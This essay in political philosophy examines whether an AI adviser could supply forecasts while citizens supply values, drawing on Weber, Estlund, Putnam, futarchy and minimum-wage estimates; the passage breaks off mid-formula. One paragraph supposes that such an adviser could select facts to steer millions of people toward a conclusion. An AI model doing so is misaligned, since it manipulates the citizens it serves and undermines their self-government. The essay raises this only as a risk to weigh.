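# Facts for AI, values for citizens: can political judgment be divided?

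## The proposed division of labour between citizens and AI

A political judgment is a conclusion about what a government ought to do, such as whether it should close a prison or ratify a treaty. Nearly every such judgment has an empirical component, which covers what is the case now and what would happen under each option, and an evaluative component, which covers which results, rights or procedures matter and how much each counts. Someone who supports raising the minimum wage, for example, has a view of how many workers will earn more and how many will lose their jobs, and a view of how much a lost job counts against another person's higher pay. Two people can agree on one component and still disagree about the policy because they differ on the other.

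Social scientists and philosophers have long asked whether different people should supply the empirical and evaluative components of political judgment. Artificial intelligence gives the question a new form, since AI systems may come to predict the results of policies better than officials, economists or voters do. One proposal is that AI should supply the empirical component and citizens should keep the evaluative one. The AI would be a facts-only adviser that reports predictions and evidence but recommends no policy. If a city council consulted it about lowering a speed limit, it would forecast road deaths and journey times with and without the change, but give no opinion on whether the safer roads justify the slower journeys.

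### Weber, Christiano and Hanson

The idea is much older than AI. In 1904 the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, explained the editorial policy of a journal that he and his coeditors had just taken over. The journal published research and also criticised legislation, so readers could fairly ask how a scientific publication could do both. Weber replied that an empirical science can never supply binding norms but can greatly help a person who has to act. Given an end, a researcher can establish which means suit it and how likely they are to succeed. If no available means will work, the researcher has in effect criticised the end as pointless in the circumstances. The researcher can also trace how pursuing the end would harm other things the person values, and check whether the ideals behind it are consistent with one another. The scientific contribution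 stops there, and the person who acts "weighs and chooses from among the values involved according to his own conscience".

Weber thought that values bear on the choice of means as well as ends. In a later lecture to students, *Science as a Vocation*, he took up Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it does not tell us what to do or how to live. Weber conceded that it does not, but he held that a teacher can still tell a student that a certain stand requires certain means. If the student finds those means repugnant, the student has to choose between the end and the means, and the teacher can only point out that the choice exists. A division that left goals to citizens and the whole question of means to specialists would therefore give the specialists more than Weber allowed them.

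Weber was also wary of questions that look purely technical. On matters such as factory inspection or poor relief, everyone may seem to share the goal and dispute only the means. Weber thought this agreement was often illusory, and that it disappears entirely in broader questions of social policy, where people dispute the standards themselves. He did not think compromise solves the problem either, because the middle course is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the extreme positions on either side. On this view, an adviser that recommends a compromise between two parties is also taking a position. Hammersley (2017) acknowledges that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality, but defends most of it and attributes the rejection largely to misconceptions.

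Weber had in mind one person making a decision. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) applies a similar division to a whole electorate. He asks how citizens can rule as equals when modern government depends on specialists and most people have little time for the details of policy. He argues, as he first did in a 1996 book, that citizens should be "the choosers of the aims of society", while the rest of the state works to realise those aims. The aims include rights and procedures as well as outcomes, and also the trade-offs between values, which citizens must settle precisely enough to guide policymaking. Christiano argues that citizens can choose aims as equals because a pluralistic society has no publicly recognised expertise about them. He grants that some people think better about aims than others do, but denies that anyone can identify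 those people in a way that the public at large would find uncontroversial.

Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, writes that citizens who set the aims are "in the driver's seat", provided that everyone else pursues those aims faithfully. In the same article he accepts a criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija that, on his original account, a society would count as democratic even if its citizens had no idea whether anyone was pursuing their aims. He now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that their aims are being pursued and some means of responding when they lose it, and he looks to safeguards such as competition between experts to provide both. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, also notes that Christiano's citizens do more than choose aims. They are a source of competing research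 programmes among the experts, and they judge how well the rest of society pursues the aims, so they do not leave empirical questions entirely to others. Anyone who puts an AI in the experts' place has to decide whether citizens keep those other jobs.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a sharper boundary in *Futarchy*, where he proposes that we "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Under futarchy, his name for this form of government, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure, inequality or the environment, and oversee its measurement after the fact. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would change that measure, and their prices yield forecasts of what will happen if the government adopts the policy. When prices clearly indicate that a proposal would raise welfare, it becomes law. *Shall we vote on values, but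 bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) presents a fuller version, with three scenarios and thirty-three design issues.

Hanson wants markets because he distrusts the obvious alternatives. He argues that democracies often adopt harmful policies that informed people had good reason to oppose beforehand. He thinks putting those people in charge would not help for long, since they might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the relevant experts. He expects similar trouble from giving them an official advisory role. His evidence for markets comes from direct comparisons with other forecasts. For example, betting markets predicted American elections better than opinion polls did, and they consistently beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. An advocate of AI advice would need evidence of the same kind.

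These schemes differ most in what happens after a prediction is made. In Weber's account, a person who learns what they would have to sacrifice for an end may give up that end. Under futarchy, nobody decides anything at that stage, because the welfare measure already determines how forecasts are judged. A facts-only adviser is closer to Weber's account, because citizens who dislike what a forecast shows about their aim can drop the aim. Hanson's voters would have to get the official measure changed.

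### Expertise and the right to rule

If some people, or some machines, really do know better, one might ask why they should stop at advice. Epistocracy is rule by those who know more or judge better. Plato's philosopher-rulers are the most famous example, and John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes is a milder one. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the underlying argument in steps:

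1. Answers to political questions can be true or false.
2. Only a small elite knows the true answers.
3. If the answers can be true or false, those who know the true ones should rule.
4. Therefore the elite should rule.

Many defenders of democracy deny the first step or the second. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others, but he rejects the third step. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, if one religion is true and knowledge entitles people to rule, then its adherents may rule everyone who doubts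 it. Few people would accept that about a faith other than their own. Estlund concludes that a justification of political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which exclude crazy and vicious views but include many mistaken ones.

He still thinks the quality of decisions matters, because if only fairness counted, a government could toss a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds even when it is mistaken, because trials have some tendency to reach the truth. Democratic laws bind in the same way, so long as democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that passes the test of acceptability.

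In an online debate, Estlund argued that extra votes for economists are unjustified because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists are wiser (Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, 2006). He added that "what makes you boss?" can have a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" is not one (Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, 2006). The economist Bryan Caplan replied that knowing best seems "a lot more satisfactory" as an answer than "because there are more of us" (Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, 2006). According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Caplan's blog, the philosopher Jason Brennan holds that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. His argument starts from these voters' incompetence, so he need not claim that expertise by itself entitles anyone to power.

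Estlund (2019) develops this challenge further in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares an equal say in politics with the right to run one's own life. Adults may make their own mistakes, but parents may overrule a small child, because the child falls below some threshold of competence and the parents can prevent serious errors. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence could override the right to an equal vote in the same way. He does not claim that it could, but he says defenders of democracy need to answer the question, including those who ground democracy in equality rather than good results. A very capable AI would make the question more pressing, since the gap between it and voters might be wider than any that has separated human elites from other voters.

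The division of labour is one way to use superior knowledge without handing over power. Estlund's argument is compatible with a voter believing an economist's forecast of job losses, because a voter can believe a forecast without obeying the forecaster. An adviser that supplies only facts likewise needs voters only to believe what it tells them.

### What changes when the adviser is an AI

Even deferring to experts only about what to believe requires some way to identify them. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives don't help people who find it as hard to work out what the expert requires of them as to assess the underlying reasons themselves. He thinks citizens in a pluralistic society will normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones.

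For predictions, public scoring offers a way around this difficulty. Suppose that, before the speed limit changes, an AI system and a group of traffic engineers each publish a probability that road deaths will fall by at least a tenth within a year. A year later, anyone can check the count. Over many such questions, even a citizen who understands nothing about traffic models can see who has predicted better by comparing their results under a proper scoring rule (a way of grading probability forecasts under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe). An AI can also answer far more of these questions than a panel of engineers, so its record would build up quickly.

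Value judgments produce no such record. Two councillors may accept the same forecast but disagree about whether the lives saved outweigh the lost minutes, and no later count will show which of them was right. Accepting this asymmetry does not require treating values as mere taste, because it concerns what people can check in public. Weber, who thought that science cannot settle the conflict between ultimate values, can accept it, but so can Estlund, who holds that there are truths about justice, and Christiano, who holds that some people understand society's proper aims better than others. The asymmetry is easy to overstate, though, since many predictions about policy never receive a clear score either.

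### Three claims behind the proposal

The proposal first assumes that an adviser can state the empirical part of a question without building a value judgment into it, and that citizens can state their values precisely enough to apply them to the forecasts. But Weber himself observed that social scientists' personal values had coloured their arguments even about simple causal connections, though he treated this as a human failing and not as a flaw in the distinction. The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Christiano expects citizens to rethink their aims once they see what a society that pursues those aims is like. If he is right, they would have to go back and forth between forecasts and values, perhaps many times on a single policy, instead of stating their values once.

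A further claim is that AI predicts better than people do and that someone can show this to the public. The demonstration has to cover the kinds of predictions that political judgments use. Most of these are conditional forecasts of what a policy would do if adopted, and since a government adopts one policy at a time, nobody observes what the rejected policy would have done. An AI that predicts election results very well might not predict the effects of a tax reform as well. Without a relevant record, citizens would be in the position Viehoff describes, unable to identify the experts, including any AI among them.

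Lastly, the adviser's role must be stable, so that a system confined to facts stays that way after people come to rely on it. Weber warned lecturers that "to let the facts speak for themselves" is the most unfair way of putting a political position across to students. A lecturer can choose the facts so that only one conclusion seems possible, in front of an audience that has to stay silent. An AI adviser could do the same, by design or by accident, to millions of people at once. Hanson objected to official human advisers, but his worry that they would serve themselves also applies to whoever builds and runs the AI. Citizens may also push the system beyond facts, because once its forecasts have proved reliable, a busy voter has an obvious reason to skip them and ask how to vote.

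## Facts, values and claims that are both

Before an AI can supply the facts and citizens the values, someone has to decide which claims are factual and which are evaluative. "The bridge will cost more than the tunnel" is clearly factual, and "the government should not torture prisoners" is clearly evaluative. But political argument also relies on sentences such as "poverty fell last year" or "this is a safe neighbourhood", which seem to both report and judge. If many of the claims that matter in politics are like this, the proposed division does not clearly assign them to either AI or citizens.

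### Hume's Law

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If a lower speed limit would save four lives a year, it does not follow that the council ought to lower it. That conclusion also needs a premise about how to weigh those lives against slower journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states this principle, which philosophers call Hume's Law, more generally: any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion has evaluative content in its premises, perhaps unstated. So even an adviser that knew every consequence of every option would need a value premise to recommend one.

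Hume's Law is often combined with a stronger thesis, that value statements are neither true nor false because someone who calls murder wrong is expressing disapproval or issuing a command. Hume went some way towards this thesis, since he thought there was no matter of fact about virtue and vice. Rudolf Carnap went further and classed the statements of normative ethics as nonsense. He was a leading logical positivist, one of the twentieth-century philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if experience can test it. But Hume's Law does not imply the stronger thesis. Nobody can derive the prisoners' heights from a prison's accounts, but the prisoners still have heights. Similarly, someone can accept that values do not follow from non-evaluative facts and still believe that there are facts about value. The division of labour relies only on Hume's Law, so it can leave open whether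 there are moral truths that an AI might come to know.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) points out in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that Hume's Law concerns the meaning of sentences, not their form. From "doing this would be good and not doing it would be bad", most people would happily infer "you ought to do this". Defenders of Hume's Law reply that the premise is already an "ought" judgment, even though it doesn't contain the word. Putnam agrees, but notes that they can tell this only because they understand what the sentence means. Sorting factual claims from value claims therefore requires interpretation and can't be done by searching a text for the word "ought".

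### Putnam on distinctions and dichotomies

Putnam mainly criticizes what he calls the fact/value dichotomy. He does not object to distinguishing facts from values. An ordinary distinction is useful in some cases, and nobody is surprised when it fails to apply in others. A dichotomy, in his sense, sorts every meaningful judgment into one of two categories, and philosophers then draw large conclusions from a judgment's category.

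Putnam's model is the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which are not. The positivists thought that every statement of physics had to be one or the other. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that scientific statements mix convention with observation, so there is no good answer to whether the conservation of energy is true by definition or by experiment. Putnam thinks Quine was right that the distinction doesn't cover every statement, including those of physics, but went too far in denying that there are any analytic truths, since the sentence about bachelors is still one.

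Putnam accepts that ethical judgments form a class with blurred edges, just as chemical judgments do. In his view, this doesn't settle whether ethical judgments are subjective, or whether all the judgments outside the class have something in common. He adds that the positivists' confidence in separating ethics from fact depended on a poor account of what a fact is. Hume thought a fact was something the senses can register, and as late as 1928 Carnap held that every factual statement could be translated into statements about a person's own sense experiences. Bacteria and electrons do not fit that account well. Putnam argues that when the positivists loosened it to make room for modern physics, they lost their reason for excluding ethics.

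This is a good argument against the view that nobody can reason about values. It is a much weaker objection to the division of labour, which rests on the narrower claim that people can publicly score forecasts but not value judgments. Putnam's view that description and evaluation are interwoven is a stronger objection, because an interwoven claim cannot be assigned to the adviser or the citizens alone.

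### Thick concepts

The British philosopher Bernard Williams used the word "thick" for concepts that describe and evaluate at once, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous". "Bad" and "right" are thin, because they evaluate but describe very little. Calling an act selfish means both that it is bad in some way and that the person gave themselves undue priority over others. Williams wrote that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, it often gives someone a reason to act.

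Some philosophers have used thick concepts to argue against Hume's Law. Philippa Foot argued that if an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude. Calling an act rude condemns it, so a description alone seems to have led to an evaluation. A common reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the same reasoning to a word whose values many people reject. By Foot's argument, an overt sexual display is lewd, and therefore bad in a way, yet plenty of people accept the description and see nothing to condemn. The reply is not decisive, since "lewd" may still apply when people refuse to use it, just as "prune" applies to a dried plum. In practice, an adviser can avoid the evaluation by reporting the offence or the display without using the thick word.

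That works only if there is a value-free description to fall back on. John McDowell argued that for many evaluative concepts there is none. He thought an outsider could not pick out exactly the acts that people call cruel without understanding what they object to, since the acts have nothing in common except what somebody with the relevant values sees in them. If "cruel" were a plain description with an attitude attached, grasping the description would be enough. According to a review of his book in the Mises Review, Putnam also thought it impossible to state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causes severe suffering," for example, covers a surgeon who has to operate without anaesthetic, and it misses quiet humiliation. "Causes needless suffering" is closer, but what counts as needless is partly a question of value.

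Some philosophers argue that description and evaluation are separate parts of a thick word's meaning, even though an outsider cannot apply the word from the description alone. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick word means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance" of a described feature. "Selfish" would then mean bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested that the meaning of a thick word fixes only the general type of property that makes a thing good or bad, not which properties of that type do so. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, challenges McDowell's side by arguing that more general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why value-free descriptions fail to match evaluative words. Elijah Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects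 the fact-value distinction but doubts that thick concepts refute it.

The two camps differ less over the division of labour than they seem to. If McDowell is right, an adviser cannot decide whether a prison regime is cruel without evaluative understanding. If Burton or Elstein and Hurka are right, it still has to judge which instances of suffering are the bad ones. It could apply the word "cruel" without a value judgment only if some value-free description fitted exactly the same cases, and Burton, Elstein and Hurka do not promise one. The adviser can still forecast hours of solitary confinement and rates of self-harm, and citizens can decide whether the result is cruel. It can also predict how many citizens would call the regime cruel without committing itself to any claim about prisons.

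### Mixed claims

The same problem appears in research that looks wholly empirical. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. "Unemployment negatively impacts well-being" is a mixed hypothesis. To test it, a researcher must decide what well-being is. Psychologists variously treat it as a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life or good functioning, and the choice can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

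In *Fact and Value*, John Dupré gives the example "The United States is a violent country". A sociologist could back it with murders per head and reported domestic violence, but most listeners would also hear a criticism. He then imagines that psychologists define a violent child as one who commits more than five aggressive acts an hour. If a psychologist tells parents that their son is violent, they will take it as a criticism of him and probably of themselves, even if the psychologist insists that it is only a measurement. Dupré thinks scientists keep using such words because the words give people reasons to act. A number on an index of violence is of little interest until someone says whether it is high or low, good or bad.

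Dupré concludes that physics is largely free of values because whether electrons have a positive or negative charge makes no immediate difference to anything we care about. This is awkward for an AI adviser meant to give only facts, since citizens will mostly ask it about things they care about. Dupré does not deny that the factual and the normative are distinct, but he denies that anyone can tell them apart just from the words in a sentence, or that every concept falls clearly on one side.

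### Poverty, unemployment, safety and violent crime

Policy words differ in where the value judgment enters. It enters "poverty" when someone draws the line. Imagine a village of five households with incomes of £10,000, £18,000, £40,000, £60,000 and £100,000. If a household is poor when it has less than £14,000, one household is poor. If it is poor when it has less than half the middle income, the line is £20,000 and two are poor. Now suppose a new road raises every income by half while prices stay the same. By the fixed line, poverty disappears, because the poorest household now has £15,000. By the relative line, which has risen to £30,000, two households are still poor. An adviser could forecast both results accurately, but whether the road ends poverty depends on whether poverty means lacking necessities or falling too far behind one's neighbours.

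Alexandrova notes that defining unemployment requires a judgment about what it takes to be involuntarily out of work. A mother who stays at home because childcare would cost more than she could earn might count either way. Dupré adds that when economists equate work with pay, raising children at home becomes a form of unemployment. If a government counts as unemployed only people who are looking for a paid job, a forecast that a reform will cut unemployment by 20,000 could come true because 20,000 people gave up looking.

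To call a power station safe is to say that its remaining risks are low enough to accept. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, but the estimate does not settle how much risk the people living nearby should bear, or in return for what. It is often easier to judge whether one design is safer than another. If one has a lower chance of every kind of accident, people can agree that it is safer without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. But if one design causes frequent minor injuries and the other a rare disaster, people must decide how much each kind of harm matters before they can say which is safer.

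The term "violent crime" combines a judgment about which acts are violent with a legislature's judgment about which acts to forbid. Dupré points out that not long ago a husband could not, by definition, rape his wife, and that this reflected a widespread assumption that she had no rights against him. When a country changes that law, recorded violent crime may rise even if no husband behaves differently. An analyst comparing the decades has to apply either the old or the new definition to the whole period, and the old one leaves out women raped by their husbands.

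### Stipulated definitions

An obvious reply is to define the word, measure what fits the definition, and treat the rest as fact. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave an influential version of this reply, distinguishing appraising, in which a person endorses an ideal, from estimating, in which a person judges how far something displays the features of a given ideal. Alexandrova shows how a researcher could turn mixed claims into estimates by making them conditional. "The road will end poverty" becomes "if poverty means an income below £14,000, the road will end it". People who think this is a poor definition of poverty can still check whether the conditional claim is true. Uwe Peters (2020) defends this approach in *Values in science*. He argues that if researchers define their terms at the outset and keep the definitions explicit, the testing and the conclusions hold whether or not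 anyone endorses the values behind the definitions.

Peters is right about that, and it strengthens the proposal. But choosing the condition still requires a value judgment, and Dupré's discussion of inflation shows how much can depend on that choice. The natural way to measure inflation is to weight each price by how much people spend on the item. Suppose the average household spends as much on food as on flights, and in one year food prices rise by a tenth while air fares fall by a tenth. Measured inflation is zero. A pensioner who never flies and spends most of her income on food has become poorer, but her pension will not rise if it follows the index. Dupré concludes that the right index depends on its purpose. A government that wants pensioners to be able to afford what they used to buy needs a different index from a government that wants to save taxpayers money.

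Alexandrova asks who should choose the definition. If researchers adopt the community's own, they will find that its members disagree, and any way of resolving the disagreement is itself a value judgment. There are also too many definitions to use them all. Peters answers that researchers could use the majority's definition or report how many people hold each one, and that neither option would bring in their own values. Alexandrova's objection is serious for a scientist who hopes to keep all values out of research. But the proposed division is meant only to keep the adviser's values out, so citizens or their representatives can make the value judgment by choosing the definition.

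Choosing a definition once may not be enough. Alexandrova argues that value judgments recur throughout the research, down to practical decisions of protocol. A researcher who defines well-being as authentic happiness has to decide what counts as authentic, and one who studies the well-being of children has to separate healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. She also thinks scientists learn about values from their findings, as when developmental psychologists who studied orphans in institutions came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being. Peters replies that whoever chooses the definitions should listen to the scientists. That would keep the scientists' knowledge from being wasted, but it would not reduce the number of choices. An adviser that asked citizens about every small choice would exhaust them, so in practice it will make many of the choices itself.

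Stipulated definitions also tend not to reach the public. An adviser may use "poverty" in a narrow sense, but people will hear the ordinary word, which implies that somebody should do something about it. Alexandrova calls it inattention when researchers overlook the value judgments they have made, and imposition when their research assumes a view of well-being that the people studied have good reason to reject. She recalls a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Peters argues that repeating the definition in the conclusions guards against both problems. It probably does for people who read the conclusions, but he concedes that scientists and science communicators still often leave such definitions out.

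### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

People who agree on a question in advance may still disagree about what it means. Polymarket is a website where users bet on yes-or-no questions. According to 404 Media, a bet opened there on May 22, 2025 on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", about Ukraine's president. Under the rules, the answer would be yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit by June 30, as determined by a consensus of credible reporting. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*, he attended a NATO summit on June 24 in a tailored jacket and button-up shirt, which many media outlets described as a suit.

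When users dispute a result, Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote in proportion to the tokens they stake. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit first resolved to yes on July 1, and a challenge followed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that "No Suit" received 93.25 per cent of the final vote and "Yes" 5.44 per cent, and that the market resolved to no on July 8, after $242 million of trading. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* contrasted the token holders' view with that of the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post. The Defiant reports a precedent from May, when the voters decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. Some losing bettors accused large token holders of manipulating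 the result.

Anyone could look at the photographs, so the dispute was over what "suit" meant. The rules fixed the dates, the kind of evidence and the source, but they left "suit" undefined, and the people who voted on its meaning disagreed with much of the press. The case shows that a stipulated question may still need an interpreter, and that people with money at stake will care who the interpreter is. A careful drafter could have asked for a matching jacket and trousers, but someone would still have had to decide what matches. Very little of this had to do with moral or political values, so the case does not show that every definition hides a value judgment. With a term like "violent crime", however, whoever rules on the borderline cases will probably ask what the statistic is for, and the answer usually involves values. Hanson's futarchy would face this difficulty constantly, since large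 sums would depend on the official measure of welfare.

### Sorting claims without a metaphysical gap

Citizens and advisers need a way of sorting claims that people with different values can use and usually agree on. They do not need to find a gap in reality between facts and values. Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims provide most of such a method. She asks researchers to make the value judgments in their measures explicit, check whether a finding holds despite disagreement about those judgments, and, if it does not, let the people concerned deliberate with experts about which judgments to adopt.

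Suppose a council asks whether a lower speed limit would make its streets safe. The adviser forecasts that deaths would fall from six a year to four. Some councillors would call the streets safe at five deaths a year or fewer, and others only at three or fewer. The adviser can report that the new limit meets one standard and fails the other, and leave the choice to the councillors. If it had forecast two deaths, it could have said that the streets would be safe by every councillor's standard, without saying which standard is right. The method depends on somebody noticing that "safe" needs a standard, which can be hard with a familiar word.

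In some disputes the two sides will never agree on a definition. An adviser can forecast how many abortions, births and maternal deaths would follow from a change in abortion law, but not how many lives the change would save. That number depends on whether a foetus counts as a life, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

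## Separating probabilities from preferences

Once a council has settled what "safe" means, it still has to combine a forecast of deaths with a view of how much those deaths matter. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard formula for this:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an option, such as lowering the speed limit, and o is one of its possible outcomes. p(o | a) is the probability of o if the government chooses a, and u(o), the utility of o, is a number for how good or bad o would be. The option's expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over all its possible outcomes. According to the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

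Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a wall that would prevent any flood. A flood would reduce utility by 100 units, and building the wall would reduce it by 8. If the chance of a flood is 10 per cent, doing nothing has an expected utility of −10, so the town should build. If the chance is 5 per cent, doing nothing has an expected utility of −5, so the town should not build. A resident who thinks a flood would be twice as bad should want the wall in both cases. Under the proposed division, the AI would supply the probabilities and citizens the utilities, and a change in one would not require a change in the other.

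### A higher minimum wage

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Democrats' first 'affordability' remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage* (2026), a column calling for the incoming Congress to raise it. The Congressional Budget Office (2021), which analyses bills for Congress without making recommendations, estimated the effects of a bill to raise the minimum to $15 by June 2025. On its average estimate, the bill would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers and the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million.

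To turn these figures into a decision, let a lost job count as a loss of 1 and let w be the value of one person leaving poverty. If nothing else matters, the rise is worth 0.9w − 1.4 (in millions), and leaving the wage alone is worth zero. So a citizen should support the rise if one person leaving poverty counts for more than 1.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.56, lost jobs. Citizens don't need to know their exact weights, only which side of 1.56 they fall on. The adviser can report this threshold without recommending anything, because it is a conditional claim like Alexandrova's, about what follows if someone holds certain values.

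Suppose three voters, Ruth, Omar and Jean, have w values of 0.8, 1.2 and 4. On the 2021 forecast, only Jean supports the rise. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* had given different figures in July 2019 for a $15 minimum by 2025: 1.3 million workers without jobs and 1.3 million fewer people in poverty. On those figures the break-even weight is exactly 1, and Omar would have supported the rise along with Jean. Moving from the 2019 forecast to the 2021 one changes only Omar's vote. Ruth opposes the rise and Jean supports it on either forecast, so agreeing on which forecast is better would not settle their disagreement. In general, a revised forecast changes the votes of people whose weights lie between the old break-even weight and the new one.

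The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) gives a later estimate for a different bill, which would have raised the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. The table shows the break-even weight alongside each pair of estimates.

| Estimate | Policy | Fewer workers employed | Fewer people in poverty | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $15 by 2025 | 1.3 million (median) | 1.3 million | 1.00 |
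| February 2021 | $15 by 2025 | 1.4 million (mean) | 0.9 million | 1.56 |
| December 2023 | $17 by 2029 | 0.7 million (mean) | 0.4 million | 1.75 |

The Congressional Budget Office warns against comparing the 2021 and 2023 results directly because the bills differ, wages had grown faster than it expected, and recent research had led it to lower its estimate of how strongly employers respond to a higher minimum wage. Still, a large change in a forecast may matter little to voters. Both effects fell by half or more, but the break-even weight barely rose, because it depends only on their ratio. Even that small increase may come from rounding. The office rounds to the nearest 0.1 million, so the true break-even weight for the $17 bill could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.1.

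Some of the shift from 1.00 to 1.56 that moved Omar probably came from reporting a different statistic. The 2019 job figure is a median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and the 2021 figure is a mean. The Congressional Budget Office explains in a note on its methods that job losses are unlikely to be much smaller than the median estimate but could be much larger, so the mean is generally further from zero. The office reviewed new research before the 2021 report and kept its 2019 range for how employers respond. An AI adviser that switched from a median to a mean could change Omar's vote without learning anything new about the economy.

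If every lost job counts equally and every escape from poverty counts equally, expected utility is w times the mean number of escapes minus the mean number of lost jobs, so the mean is the one of the two statistics that the formula needs. But the mean is not enough for a citizen who thinks very large job losses are disproportionately bad. Suppose there is an even chance of losing no jobs and of losing 2.8 million, which averages 1.4 million, and that 0.9 million people leave poverty either way. A citizen whose w is 2 values those escapes as much as 1.8 million jobs and supports the rise. Now suppose the same citizen counts every lost job beyond the first million double. The bad outcome then counts as 1 + 2 × 1.8 = 4.6 million lost jobs, half of that is 2.3 million, and the citizen opposes the rise. To serve both kinds of citizen, an adviser has to report the whole range of possible results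 with their probabilities.

Two results are also too few. The 2021 bill would have directly affected about 17 million workers earning less than $15. Even if all 1.4 million lost jobs were theirs, 15.6 million of them would get a raise. A citizen who thinks ten raises make up for one lost job would accept up to 1.56 million lost jobs for those raises, and so would support the bill even without caring about poverty. The two results overlap as well. The poverty figure is net, so somebody who loses a job and falls into poverty counts in both. A voter's weight on a lost job should therefore leave out the harm of becoming poor, and few voters would know to do that. Anyone who objects on principle to the state setting wages has no break-even weight.

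### Varying the weights by computer

The Congressional Budget Office's interactive tool *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, last updated in January 2024, lets a user choose a target minimum wage between $12 and $17. It then displays the estimated effects on jobs, incomes and poverty, with a range that the office thinks has a two-thirds chance of containing the true result. If users could also enter a value for w, the tool would perform the calculation above.

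Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a system that does vary the weights, for policies meant to reduce harms from AI in the media. They started from short scenarios about political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, and from lists of possible remedies that members of the public had suggested, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. For political manipulation there were 31 remedies, which make just over two billion possible combinations. A language model rewrites each scenario as if a given combination were in force, and a model aligned with ratings from the public scores how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. A search program then looks for combinations with a high score:

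F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost as judged by a panel of the researchers, and D measures how much members of the public agree with the remedies and consider them a priority. The user sets the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights, the search picked a few low-cost, popular remedies. With most of the weight on reducing harm, it picked many more.

This shows how easily a computer can work through different values once it has forecasts. But AI is not yet supplying the facts here. Barnett and colleagues point out that M reflects perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they recommend the method only for choosing which policies to study further. D mixes a forecast with a value judgment, since people presumably call a remedy a priority partly because they expect it to work. Adding D to M therefore counts some beliefs about effectiveness twice. It would be cleaner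 to ask the public which results they want and leave the choice of remedies to the formula.

### When choices do not reveal beliefs

So far Omar's weight has been given. Economists often infer people's values from their choices, and his weight might be inferred from his past votes in the same way. The inference works if utilities don't depend on what else happens, but it can fail if they do.

The standard framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. It distinguishes outcomes from possible states of the world, which the person choosing does not control, such as a boom or a slump. An option leads to a particular outcome in each state. The person assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that when an outcome has the same utility in every state, the person's preferences between options determine a single set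 of probabilities.

But losing a job is worse in a slump, when new ones are scarce. To allow for this, write the utility of outcome x in state s as u(s, x). The expected utility of an option a, which leads to outcome a(s) in state s, is then

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a(s))

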